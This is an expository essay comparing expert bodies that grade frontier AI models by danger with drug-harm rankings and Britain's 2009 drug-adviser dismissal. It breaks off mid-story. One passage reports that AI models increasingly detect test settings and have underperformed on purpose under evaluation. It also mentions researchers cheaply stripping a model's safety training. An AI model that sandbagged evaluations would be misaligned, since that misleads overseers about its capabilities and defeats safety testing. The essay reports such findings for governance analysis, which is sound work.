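# Expert bodies that classify AI systems by dangerousness, and how to protect them from political capture

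## What it means to classify something by how dangerous it is

Classifying substances, products or technologies by dangerousness means sorting them into ranked categories, or tiers, each with its own legal duties or restrictions. British law, for example, puts heroin in Class A and cannabis in Class B, and people who sell Class A drugs face longer prison sentences. The European Union's AI Act similarly sorts uses of AI. It bans some, such as social scoring, imposes heavy duties on others, such as helping to decide who gets a job, and leaves uses of minimal risk alone. An institution that assigns tiers, or formally recommends them, is a classification body.

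Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now also receive tiers. Their developers grade them, the European Commission grades them with advice from a panel of scientists, and in June 2026 President Trump gave a similar task to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency.

### Four steps

A classification has four steps, which public debate often treats as one. Someone gathers evidence, such as death records, laboratory studies or test results. Someone assesses harm, reaching a finding about how dangerous the thing is. Someone assigns a tier by comparing that finding with the definitions of the tiers. Finally, someone attaches legal consequences, such as prison terms for sellers or a duty on manufacturers to report accidents. A single ministry can do all of this, or several institutions can divide the steps.

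Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, summarises a list by Julia Black and Robert Baldwin in which a regulator defines who or what is at risk, decides how much risk is tolerable, assesses the risk, sorts it into categories, and links the categories to institutions and resources. The first two steps are value choices that experiments cannot settle. Fry, again following Black, gives the example of a regulator who must compare a loss of biodiversity with a rise in poverty, two harms with no common unit of measurement. Anyone who defines a risk tier makes such choices, whether or not they notice. An expert body therefore has good reason to state its value choices openly, since political opponents will otherwise find them and present them as bias.

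### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm regardless of exposure, while risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given actual exposure and safeguards. The best-known body that classifies by hazard alone is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO).

For each volume of its monographs, IARC convenes a working group of outside scientists, who meet for about eight days and place each agent (a chemical, a virus, an occupation) in one of four groups. Under IARC's (2019) rules, an agent belongs in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", when studies of people show a causal link to cancer and the scientists can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. An agent can also be placed in Group 1 if there is sufficient evidence from animals and strong evidence of a cancer mechanism in exposed people.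 Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", generally requires two of three findings: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, or strong evidence that the agent has the typical properties of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA. At least one must involve people or human cells. Group 2B means "possibly carcinogenic" and Group 3 "not classifiable". The words "probably" and "possibly" indicate how strong the evidence is and have no numerical meaning.

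Processed meat shows how much this ranking can differ from a ranking by danger. In 2015 a working group of 22 experts from ten countries put it in Group 1, alongside tobacco and asbestos. The WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers on the decision, cites estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about 1 million for tobacco. Eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%, which would raise a lifetime risk of 5%, for example, to 5.9%. Red meat is in the lower Group 2A because the human evidence is weaker, but if the suspected link is causal, diets high in red meat could account for 50,000 deaths a year, more than processed meat.

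The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that IARC's scheme systematically overstates cancer hazards and distorts regulation and litigation, because judges and regulators read a hazard label as a statement about everyday danger. This misreading does happen, and in 2019 IARC changed the title of its series from the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards". But the complaint is mostly about how other people use the label. IARC carries out only the first three steps and leaves regulation and legislation to governments, without making recommendations on either. It grades hazards even where risk looks low because exposure may be widespread at low levels, and in many populations nobody has measured it.

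That reason is stronger for an AI model that nobody has released yet, because there is no exposure to measure. Fry argues that some effects of new AI systems are "unknown unknowns", where nobody can calculate either the harm or its probability, and that calling them risks implies a precision that no one has. Developers have responded by grading mainly what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the schemes as they stood in March of that year. Google DeepMind defined one level by whether a model could significantly help a trained expert develop new biological threats, which is a measure of hazard. OpenAI scored its models before and after safeguards, and would deploy only those that scored "medium" or lower afterwards. The second score is closer to a measure of risk, though it depends on how well the company has judged its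 own safeguards.

### Who gives an AI model its tier

The developer, a threshold written into law, or an independent body can determine a frontier model's tier. Toh and Jain (2026) compare these options in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

Most often, the developer assigns the tier. In a published framework, the company promises to tighten security or restrict release if a model crosses a set threshold on evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. This method is fast because the people who built the model also test it, but nobody outside the company has to verify the result. The frameworks also cover different dangers and define their thresholds differently, so two companies could put the same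 model in different tiers.

A legal threshold leaves less to judgement. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and politicians have little room to distort the figure. Toh and Jain call statutory thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. Training compute also becomes a worse proxy over time, because algorithms get more efficient and developers now gain capability by using more computing power while a model works on an answer, which a count of training operations does not include. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a group based mainly in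 Beijing, accordingly defines frontier AI by capability and sets no numerical threshold.

Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would certify tiers against published evaluations. They are promoting their own tier system, but the argument for an independent body does not depend on it. Such a body can use judgement, which a fixed number does not allow, and it has no product to sell. However, it needs access to the models, and people able to test them.

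The United States has a body to judge how dangerous AI models are, but it is not independent. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order applies only to developers who choose to take part and creates no licensing requirement.

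### Override and capture

Ministers are often entitled to reject scientific advice. A minister can accept an assessment in full and still choose a stricter tier because the police want one or the public would not accept a looser one. This is a political override, in which an elected or politically appointed official departs from the experts' advice. The advice stays on the record, and legislators, courts and voters can ask the official to justify the difference.

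Political capture occurs when officials control the experts' finding itself. An override changes the tier or its legal consequences, whereas capture interferes with the evidence and the assessment. One practical way to tell them apart is to check whether an outsider can later find out what the experts concluded from the evidence. Legality is a poor test, because a minister who fills a council with loyal friends may break no law.

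Every assessment contains value choices, so an official can argue in good faith that the experts gave too little weight to, for example, street disorder. If the official publishes that argument and then departs from the advice, that is an override, whereas arranging for the experts to reach the preferred answer is capture, even if the argument was a good one.

Capture reaches an expert body by five main routes:

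- Appointment. Officials choose members whose conclusions they can predict, or leave seats empty.
- Dismissal. Officials remove an expert whose findings or public remarks embarrass them, as a British minister did in 2009 to the chair of the government's drug advisers. The members who remain can draw their own conclusions.
- Deciding before the advice arrives. An official announces the tier first and asks for the assessment afterwards, which leaves the experts to agree or to look irrelevant.
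- Secrecy. Officials withhold the evidence, the criteria or the finding, so that nobody outside can check whether the tier follows from them.
- Moving the task. Officials hand the work to a different institution, one with other loyalties or less expertise.

The American scheme for AI has features of the last two. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the determination rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August and had still not released it in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October and unclear about which models it covered. Some of this has ordinary explanations,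 since the NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and a published test soon ends up in training data and stops being a useful measure. None of this shows that an official distorted a finding, but outsiders would have great difficulty finding out if one had.

Industry capture is the same kind of control by the firms whose products are being classified. Firms can gain it through means such as paid consultancies, lobbying and selective release of data. To guard against this, IARC requires every participant to declare financial interests, research funding and public positions. It publishes the names and a summary of the interests about two months before the meeting, so that outsiders can report omissions, and it forbids observers and third parties to lobby the members. An expert with essential knowledge but a conflict of interest may join the discussion as an "invited specialist", but may not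 draft the sections on cancer data or take part in the evaluation. When AI developers assign their own tiers, there is no separate body for them to capture.

To judge how well such a body is protected, one can ask how it weighs evidence, how it treats dissent among its members, and who can overrule or remove its experts. IARC weighs evidence by published criteria, although a working group may depart from them in exceptional cases if it explains why. It aims for consensus, and where members differ substantially, the monograph may summarise the alternative interpretations and how much support each had. This leaves those at the meeting considerable discretion over how dissent is reported. There is little opportunity to overrule or remove the experts, because IARC makes no regulatory decision for a government to reverse, and each volume has a new working group, so there is no permanent membership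 to purge. Influence over IARC would have to come through the choice of members, which IARC makes itself.

### Why compare AI with drugs

Drug control has the longest record of experts and politicians fighting over tiers. The main American and British drug laws date from 1970 and 1971. Since then, scheduling, the placing of a drug in a legal tier, has led to dismissals, lawsuits and ignored recommendations, often over the same few substances under successive governments. The AI bodies are too young to have a comparable record. The drug record is a good guide to how officials treat experts who bring unwelcome findings, but it is much less useful on how to test an AI model.

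AI systems change faster than drugs do. MDMA is the same molecule it was in 1984, so a committee can spend two years classifying it without the answer going out of date. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. A model can also become more dangerous after a body assigns its tier, if someone connects it to new tools or gives it wider permissions, so the World Internet Conference group calls for regular reassessment. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, others can alter it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, so a tier based on the original's safeguards may be wrong for the altered copies.

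The evidence also comes from different sources. Hospitals, coroners, police laboratories and universities produce most of what is known about illegal drugs, and the drugs' makers submit no data. AI developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong in training and how it did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build and companies hold internal models stronger than any they have released. An AI classification body therefore depends on the firms it grades more than drug advisers ever have, and industry capture is the more pressing worry for it.

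AI models also differ from drugs in that they can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, and that in some experiments they have performed below their ability under evaluation, so a low score may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Finally, drug advisers can count deaths, addictions and arrests, but a body that grades a model before release has no comparable data on the gravest dangers. It faces what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

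## Ranking drugs by harm: the method and the dispute over it

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with Class A meant for the most dangerous. In 2007 and again in 2010, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and several colleagues asked panels of experts to score the harms of common drugs, and found almost no relation between the scores and the classes. Researchers in several other countries have since copied the method. Some drug-policy scholars think it is a poor guide to choosing a drug's class, however good the experts are.

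### The 2007 ranking

Nutt, King and colleagues (2007), in *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs*, divided harm into physical harm, dependence and social harm, with three parameters for each. Physical harm covered acute effects such as fatal poisoning, chronic effects, and the dangers of injecting. Dependence covered the intensity of the pleasure, psychological dependence and physical dependence. Social harm covered intoxication, health-care costs and other social harms. Experts scored each drug from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk) on all nine parameters, and the drug's overall score was the unweighted average.

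Two groups scored the drugs. The researchers sent a questionnaire on 14 substances to 77 psychiatrists who specialised in addiction, and 29 replied. A more varied group, which included chemists, pharmacologists, forensic scientists, doctors and people from the police and legal services, scored 20 substances over four meetings, each attended by between eight and 16 members. This second group used a Delphi procedure, in which members scored a drug alone, saw everyone's scores, discussed the reasoning behind the outliers, and could then revise their own scores before the researchers took the mean. The two groups gave similar scores to the 14 substances they both assessed. That is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because experts in one field read the same literature and can share its mistakes.

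Heroin came first with an average score of 2.8 and cocaine second with 2.3. Alcohol was fifth (1.9), tobacco ninth (1.6), cannabis eleventh (1.3) and ecstasy eighteenth (1.1). Ecstasy and LSD, which came fourteenth, were both in Class A, the same class as heroin. Of the eight substances with the highest scores, three were in Class A and two had no class, and the same was true of the eight with the lowest scores.

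Nutt and colleagues acknowledged that a plain average weights every parameter equally and can hide an extreme danger. They gave the example of MPTP, a contaminant of some designer drugs, which can cause severe Parkinson's disease after a single dose. A substance that scored 3 on one parameter and 0 on the other eight would average only 0.33, less than half the score of khat, a mild stimulant leaf that ranked last. Tobacco ranked in the middle for the same reason. It causes more drug-related deaths than any other drug, but its short-term and social effects are unremarkable.

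### The 2010 ranking

At a special meeting in 2009, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's expert advisers, drew up a longer list of 16 criteria. Before a panel used the list to score drugs, the home secretary dismissed Nutt as the council's chair, and the work moved to a new body outside government, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports the result.

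The ranking used multicriteria decision analysis, which compares options by scoring them on several criteria, weighting the criteria and adding up the results. Planners had already applied this method to nuclear waste disposal. Nine of the 16 criteria concern harm to the user, including death from the drug's own toxicity, death it causes less directly (through road accidents or HIV, for example), dependence, and the loss of a job, a home or relationships. The other seven concern harm to others: injury, crime, environmental damage, family breakdown and neglect, damage abroad, economic cost and the decline of communities.

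The panel met for one day in June 2010 and scored 20 drugs by open discussion. On each criterion, it gave the most harmful drug 100 and scored the others relative to it. A score of 50 meant that a drug was half as harmful as the worst one, and zero meant no harm.

The panel then had to weight the criteria, because a score of 100 on one is not necessarily as bad as 100 on another. For example, the worst drug for environmental damage may do far less harm than the worst drug for mortality. Members compared the swing from 0 to 100 on one criterion with the same swing on another, judging both how big each difference was and how much they cared about it. Among the physical harms to users, they thought the swing in indirect deaths mattered most and gave it 100, with 80 for the swing in deaths from toxicity. After similar comparisons across all the groups of criteria, a computer rescaled the weights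 to add up to 100%. Indirect deaths got 6.4% and deaths from toxicity 5.1%, which keeps the ratio of 100 to 80.

A drug's overall harm, H, is then a weighted sum:

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆, where w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₆ = 1

Here s₁ is the drug's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight as a fraction of 1, and so on up to the sixteenth. The 2007 average follows the same formula, with nine criteria each weighted at one ninth.

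Economic cost (12.8%), injury to others (11.5%), crime (10.2%) and family adversities (8.9%) had the heaviest weights. These four harms to others made up 43% of the total weight. All harms to others made up 54%, and harms to users 46%.

| Substance | British class in 2010 | 2007 score (0 to 3) | 2010 score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | none | 1.9 | 72 |
| Heroin | A | 2.8 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | A | scored with cocaine | 54 |
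| Cocaine | A | 2.3 | 27 |
| Tobacco | none | 1.6 | 26 |
| Cannabis | B (C in 2007) | 1.3 | 20 |
| Ecstasy | A | 1.1 | 9 |
| LSD | A | 1.2 | 7 |

The correlation between the 2010 scores and the legal classes was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Cannabis, in Class B, scored more than twice as high as ecstasy, in Class A.

Much of alcohol's rise from fifth in 2007 to first in 2010 came from the change of method. Alcohol ranked fourth for harm to users, behind crack, heroin and methamphetamine, but 46 of its 72 points came from harm to others, compared with 21 points for heroin and 17 for crack. The 2010 method gave harm to others far more weight than the 2007 method, which had three social parameters. Nutt and colleagues also point to the finer scale used in 2010. On the 2007 scale of 0 to 3, the most harmful drug could score only about three times as high as the least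 harmful, whereas in 2010 it scored about 14 times as high.

Some of the panel's scores could be checked against data. For five drugs, its lethality scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with death statistics. Its dependence scores had a correlation of 0.95 with an American survey, also for five drugs, three of which (heroin, cocaine and cannabis) were in the first comparison. High correlations are not hard to get with only five drugs. Across 12 substances, the lethality scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratio between a lethal dose and a usual one. For many of the criteria, including most of the social ones, the panel had no data to check against and relied on its own judgement.

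### How the weights decide the order

A drug's rank can depend heavily on the weights given to the criteria. Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel scores three drugs on harm to users and harm to others. Drug X kills many of its users but rarely affects anyone else, drug Z does its users little harm but often makes them violent, and drug Y is moderately harmful in both respects.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total with weights 70/30 | Total with weights 30/70 |
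|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 10 | 73 | 37 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Z | 20 | 100 | 44 | 76 |

If harm to users has 70% of the weight, X scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 and the order is X, Y, Z. If harm to others has 70%, X scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37 and the order is Z, Y, X. If the law put every drug with 70 points or more in its top class, X would be there under the first set of weights and Z under the second, even though the panel's view of the facts was the same.

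Changing the weights cannot reverse the order of every pair of drugs, however. If one drug scores higher than another on both harm to users and harm to others, it stays ahead whatever the weights are. In the 2010 results, ecstasy scored 9 points in total, fewer than heroin scored for either harm to users (34) or harm to others (21), so shifting weight between the two can never put ecstasy above heroin. Alcohol and crack can change places because crack did more harm to its users and alcohol did more to everyone else. Nutt and colleagues calculated that crack would take first place if the weight on harm to users rose from 46% to nearly 70%. Someone who thought that drug laws exist mainly to protect people from harming themselves could reasonably choose that weight.

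They also found that heroin would overtake alcohol if the weight on either mortality criterion rose by more than 15 percentage points, and that tobacco would overtake alcohol only if the weight on direct damage to health rose from about 4% to over 70%. They concluded that the ranking is very stable, because only large changes, or several modest ones together, shift it much. This kind of test, known as sensitivity analysis, is probably the most useful part of the method for a classification body, because it shows which comparisons depend on value judgments and which hold under almost any weights.

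### Rankings in other countries

Van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues (2015), in *European rating of drug harms*, had 40 experts from 21 EU countries score drugs on the same 16 criteria. Alcohol scored 72 again, heroin 55 and crack 50, and the correlation with the British scores was 0.99. The European panel gave crime a weight of 2.9%, against the British panel's 10.2%, and scored crack's contribution to crime at 20 instead of 80, but crack still ranked third.

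The ranking changed more in Australia. Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019), in *The Australian drug harms ranking study*, gathered 25 people, including emergency doctors, a police officer, a children's magistrate and specialists in homelessness and Aboriginal health. Alcohol came first with a score of 77, but crystal methamphetamine came second, ahead of heroin, and cannabis came thirteenth, compared with eighth in Britain and Europe. Fentanyls, synthetic opioids that were not on the British list, ranked as the most harmful to the individual user.

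*The New Zealand drug harms ranking study* (Crossin, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) changed the criteria as well as the panel. Its 23 experts added "spiritual harm" and "intergenerational harm" to reflect a Māori view of the world, and merged two of the older criteria, for a total of 17. According to Crossin, in *A drug harms ranking study for Aotearoa New Zealand*, the team had meant to keep the new criteria for a separate Māori ranking, but the panel found them useful for everyone. Eight of the experts also scored the drugs for people aged 12 to 17. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug both overall and for the young, while cannabis was ninth overall and sixth for the young. Cocaine ranked surprisingly low because supply in New Zealand is low and prices are high, so the typical user takes little of it.

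All four panels since 2010 have ranked alcohol first overall and fourth for harm to users, with psychedelics close to the bottom, but these should not be counted as four independent confirmations. Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, point out that one senior author (Nutt) took part in all five expert-panel studies, including the one from 2007, and think this probably made the results more alike. Nutt did not score drugs in the European or Australian exercises, but he helped to guide both panels through the method, and the European organisers found their experts through the network of the committee he had founded. The panels started with the same list of criteria and reached their scores by group discussion. The European organisers did not collect individual ratings, so nobody can now tell how far any of the 40 experts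 disagreed with the final figures.

Studies that asked different people or used different methods ranked alcohol a little lower. Bonnet, Specka and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, surveyed German specialists in addiction medicine, who ranked crack, methamphetamine and heroin as the most harmful of 30 substances, alcohol fourth and cannabis sixteenth. In New Zealand, Wilkins, Rychert and colleagues (2025), in *A new index challenges common beliefs about drug use and harm*, used answers from more than 4,800 people to a national drug survey. Respondents reported whether alcohol or drugs had harmed them in the past six months in any of 12 areas of life, how badly, and which substance caused the harm. Heroin, methamphetamine and GHB, a sedative that people take at parties, had the highest scores, and alcohol came sixth. This index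 differs from the expert rankings mainly in which harms it counts. It leaves out most harm to other people and most slow-developing illness, and the expert panels put alcohol only slightly higher, in fourth place, when they ranked harm to users alone.

### The objections and the replies

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argued in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* that the 2010 ranking had technical faults and that even a perfect ranking would not tell a government how to schedule drugs. Rolles and Measham (2011) also disputed the rankings' method and their usefulness to policymakers in *Questioning the method and utility of ranking drug harms in drug policy*.

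The main technical fault, according to Caulkins and colleagues, is that the two halves of the score measure different things. The panel judged harm to users by what a drug does to each person who takes it, but judged harm to others mostly for the country as a whole, which depends on how many people take the drug. The sum therefore measures neither the danger to one person nor the total damage to society. Tobacco scored 26 and GHB 19, which implies that tobacco does only about a third more harm, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and around 50,000 GHB users. The panel had given both drugs 37 for harm to users, and tobacco's far larger number of users affected only the other half of the sum. Caulkins and colleagues called this "analytical malpractice".

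Bonomo and colleagues addressed this criticism by recalculating their results, multiplying each drug's scores for harm to users by the share of Australians who used it. Alcohol stayed first, with cigarettes second. Cannabis rose from thirteenth to fourth, and fentanyls, which only about 0.1% of Australians had used in the past year, fell from near the top to seventeenth. The adjustment therefore greatly changes the ranking of drugs that are common but mild, or rare but deadly, without changing alcohol's position.

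A classification body need not prefer the version that counts users. That version corresponds roughly to risk, and the other to hazard. A drug may have few users because the law restricts it or because it has only just arrived. A body that ranked fentanyls near the bottom because they had few users would treat them more leniently when they are easiest to control. Bonomo and colleagues recommended preparing for a rise in fentanyl use, regardless of where fentanyls ranked in the adjusted table.

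The harm a drug does also depends on the law. The 2010 criteria count a criminal record and imprisonment as harms to the user, and the cost of police and prisons as a harm to others. Banning a drug can therefore raise its score, and a minister could then cite that score to justify the ban. Caulkins and colleagues add that methamphetamine pollutes because people make it in crude illegal laboratories, a problem that would disappear if it were legal. Crossin accepts the point for New Zealand, and attributes the higher scores of drugs such as cannabis largely to current policy. Māori are 17% of the population there but 48% of those convicted of possessing drugs. Cohen (2010) notes in *The concept of drug harms* that a drug's alleged harms and the penalties for using it both vary by country.

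Nutt, King and Phillips conceded in 2010 that an ideal model would separate the harms of a drug from the harms of controlling it, and that their results might not apply in countries with different laws. Later panels did not make this separation. The Australian team understandably kept the criteria unchanged so that results could be compared across countries, but doing so repeated the most serious flaw of the earlier studies.

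Caulkins and colleagues also object to adding the criteria together at all. The weighted sum assumes that the level of one harm does not affect the importance of another, but dependence makes other harms matter more. A substance that people cannot stop taking is of little concern if it does them no other harm, and so is a poison that nobody wants to take. The serious concern is a substance that combines harm with a strong pull to keep using it. Under the 2010 weights, a substance with 100 for dependence and 0 for everything else would score 5.7, about the same as magic mushrooms, and a poison with 100 for toxicity alone would score 5.1. A formula that multiplied dependence by harm would avoid this problem, though Caulkins and colleagues admit that such models are harder for experts to use and for politicians to follow.

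The single figure also leaves out the benefits of drugs. Caulkins and colleagues say that alcohol is legal partly because societies give weight to the pleasure it brings, and that governments ignore the same pleasure when it comes from other drugs. Nutt, King and Phillips had already listed this omission among the limits of their study.

The most basic dispute is over who should set the weights. Caulkins and colleagues point out that a panel which values deaths from toxicity at 80% of indirect deaths is expressing its values rather than reporting a finding about drugs. In their view the public cannot hand this task to scientists without asking whether the scientists' values are representative. Nutt, King and Phillips also distinguish between a level of damage and how much it matters, and say that nobody can check the weights against objective data. They thought the best way to set the weights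 was for a group of experts to work towards consensus, and they planned to try other groups, including members of the public. Caulkins and colleagues have the better case, because expertise in how cocaine affects the heart gives a scientist no special authority on whether a burglary is worse than a neglected child.

As an alternative, Caulkins and colleagues proposed a "harm matrix", a table with drugs in the rows, kinds of harm in the columns, and no total. Each drug would need at least two rows, one for its present legal status and one projecting its harms under a different status. Policymakers would see, for example, that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little organ damage, while nicotine overdoses kill few people but smoking kills hundreds of thousands over time.

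Nutt replied in the journal *Addiction* under the title "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) summarises the exchange. Nutt agreed that the 2007 model was imperfect but thought it was the best analysis available and good enough to be useful. He added that every decision about a drug's class already reduces its harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to working with such figures. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson answered that if the public finds several dimensions hard to grasp, that difficulty should be overcome and does not justify a faulty method.

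Other contributors to the debate mostly sided with Nutt on practical grounds. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, from Canada, thought the urgent problem was that governments ignored evidence altogether, and that they would ignore a more refined ranking too. Robin Room, from Australia, observed that national schedules still rest on United Nations treaties of 1961 and 1971, and welcomed anything that opened them to question. Isidore Obot, from Nigeria, wanted researchers to develop more complex tools and valued the ranking as something they could improve.

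Nutt's argument about single points is strong. A law with three classes does reduce all of a drug's harms to one of three positions, and before 2007 it did so with no published method. But the argument justifies only comparing a score with the existing classes. It does not show that the score should decide the class, since a government that changes a drug's class also changes its harm.

### What a score can settle about a tier

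Harm scores can show that two drugs do not belong in the same tier, if tiers are meant to reflect harm. No plausible weighting of harm to users against harm to others brings ecstasy's score near heroin's, so a government that keeps both in Class A needs another justification. It might believe that moving ecstasy to a lower class would encourage more people to take it, or that voters would object. A panel that has scored only the harms under the present law cannot judge either claim from its scores, because both are about the effects of changing the law.

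Harm scores also don't determine where one tier ends and the next begins. Nutt and colleagues wrote in 2007 that sharp categories are essentially arbitrary unless the scores have obvious gaps, and they found only the hint of one, in the middle of the list, between buprenorphine (an opioid) and cannabis. They suggested that if Britain kept three classes, Class A could cover drugs that scored at least as high as alcohol, and Class C those that scored no higher than cannabis. The 2010 scores have a wide gap between crack at 54 and methamphetamine at 33, and a top class drawn there would contain alcohol, heroin and crack. Yet putting alcohol in Class A would impose something like American Prohibition, with its gang violence, on a country that already has tens of millions of drinkers. In response to alcohol's score, Nutt, King and Phillips instead recommended aggressive measures against the harm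 it does.

Ranking drugs one at a time also ignores how they are connected. Caulkins and colleagues observe that any cut-off between 27 and 54 would ban crack but permit powder cocaine, which is easily turned into crack. The scores also give little help in setting the size of penalties. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* treats the 2010 figures as informative about methamphetamine's place among stimulants, but warns that they "do not function as sentencing tables".

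Even if its ranking is wrong, the method is useful to a body that fears political interference because the scores and weights appear separately. A minister who cares more about street crime than the experts do can publish different weights and the ranking they produce. That would be an override, and anyone could repeat the calculation. A minister who pressed the panel to raise cannabis's score for mental impairment would be interfering with the assessment itself, and other scientists could compare the new score with the medical evidence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggested going further, with a public consultation on the weights, since politicians, lawmakers and the public might well value the harms differently from the experts.

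## Britain's drug advisers: the 2009 dismissal and what followed

A British home secretary who wants to move a drug between classes must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), but may reject its advice. Home secretaries have rejected its advice on cannabis, ecstasy, khat and nitrous oxide. In October 2009 the home secretary also dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, for criticising such decisions in public. Ministers then promised in writing to treat advisers better, and later disputes have tested those promises.

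### What the law requires

Under the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, the council must keep drug misuse in the United Kingdom under review and advise ministers on it, whether or not they have asked. Its advice can cover the law, treatment, public education and research. The council must also consider any question ministers refer to it.

Under section 2 of the Act, the government changes a drug's classification by an Order in Council, a kind of secondary legislation, and both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. The home secretary may put the draft before Parliament only "after consultation with or on the recommendation of the Advisory Council". The home secretary must therefore consult the council but may lawfully reject its advice. The Act does not require the home secretary to publish reasons for rejecting advice, or to wait before rejecting it. The remaining check is the vote in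 Parliament, which a government with a majority seldom loses.

A drug's class sets the maximum sentences for possession and dealing. Sir David Omand, a retired civil servant who had once run the Home Office, reviewed the council for the department in 2010. According to his *Report of the 2010 NDPB Review of the Advisory Council* (Omand, 2010), possession then carried up to seven years in prison for Class A, five for Class B and two for Class C. Dealing carried up to life for Class A and 14 years for Class B or C.

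The home secretary appoints at least 20 members to the council and chooses one of them as chair. Until 2011, Schedule 1 to the Act required the council to include at least one person with wide and recent experience in each of six fields (medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry and other chemistry), as well as people who knew the social problems of drug misuse. Members served three-year terms. The schedule contains no rule about dismissal, so it neither limits the grounds nor gives members the right to a hearing. The home secretary, whose policy the council may criticise, can therefore dismiss any member.

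### Cannabis and ecstasy

Cannabis was in Class B from the start. In October 2001 the home secretary, David Blunkett, told MPs that he was inclined to move it to Class C and would ask for the council's opinion. The council agreed in 2002, and the change took effect in January 2004. Blunkett had announced his preference before the council gave its advice, but this caused little trouble because the council agreed with him. Scientists later criticised his successors for doing the same. The next home secretary, Charles Clarke, asked the council to review the decision in 2005, after new studies had linked cannabis to psychosis. It advised leaving the drug in Class C, and Clarke accepted.

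Gordon Brown became prime minister in June 2007, and within weeks his government asked for a third review. According to Omand, the council took into account Home Office research on the strength of cannabis, a public consultation held by the Home Office, and an opinion poll that the council had commissioned. But in April 2008, before the council had reported, Brown said in a television interview that much of the cannabis on the streets was now of lethal quality, and that the government had to send young people a message. The council published its report on 7 May, with most members in favour of Class C. On the same day the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, told the House of Commons that cannabis would go back to Class B, which it did in January 2009.

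Smith said in that statement that she was unsure how stronger strains would affect young people's mental health in the long run, and that she preferred caution where the harm was in doubt. She also mentioned public perception and policing. None of these reasons required her to dispute the council's account of the evidence, so her decision was a political override, with both the advice and the reasons on the public record. Its weakness was that Brown had already committed himself, so nobody can tell whether any finding by the council would have changed the outcome. The move had a limited legal effect, raising the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five and leaving the maximum for dealing at 14.

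The council's advice on ecstasy met the same response within weeks. In February 2009 it recommended moving MDMA, the drug's active ingredient, from Class A to Class B. The Home Office had already made clear that ecstasy would stay in Class A, and Smith rejected the advice the day the report came out. Her department said that ecstasy can kill unpredictably and that no dose is safe. Both points are compatible with the council's view that ecstasy does much less harm than heroin or crack, so the government never had to explain where the council had gone wrong. Colin Blakemore, a neuroscientist and former head of the Medical Research Council, later argued in the Science Media Centre's *reaction to the sacking of David Nutt* that the government could not expect its experts to keep quiet if it rejected their advice before they had published it.

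### The dismissal

Nutt had been the council's chair for a few months when it reported on ecstasy. In January 2009 he had published a short paper in the *Journal of Psychopharmacology* about "equasy", his name for an addiction to horse riding. He estimated that riding led to a serious accident about once every 350 outings, while ecstasy caused serious harm about once every 10,000 episodes of use. He asked why society tolerates such risks in a sport but not in a drug. Smith made him apologise days before the council published its advice on ecstasy.

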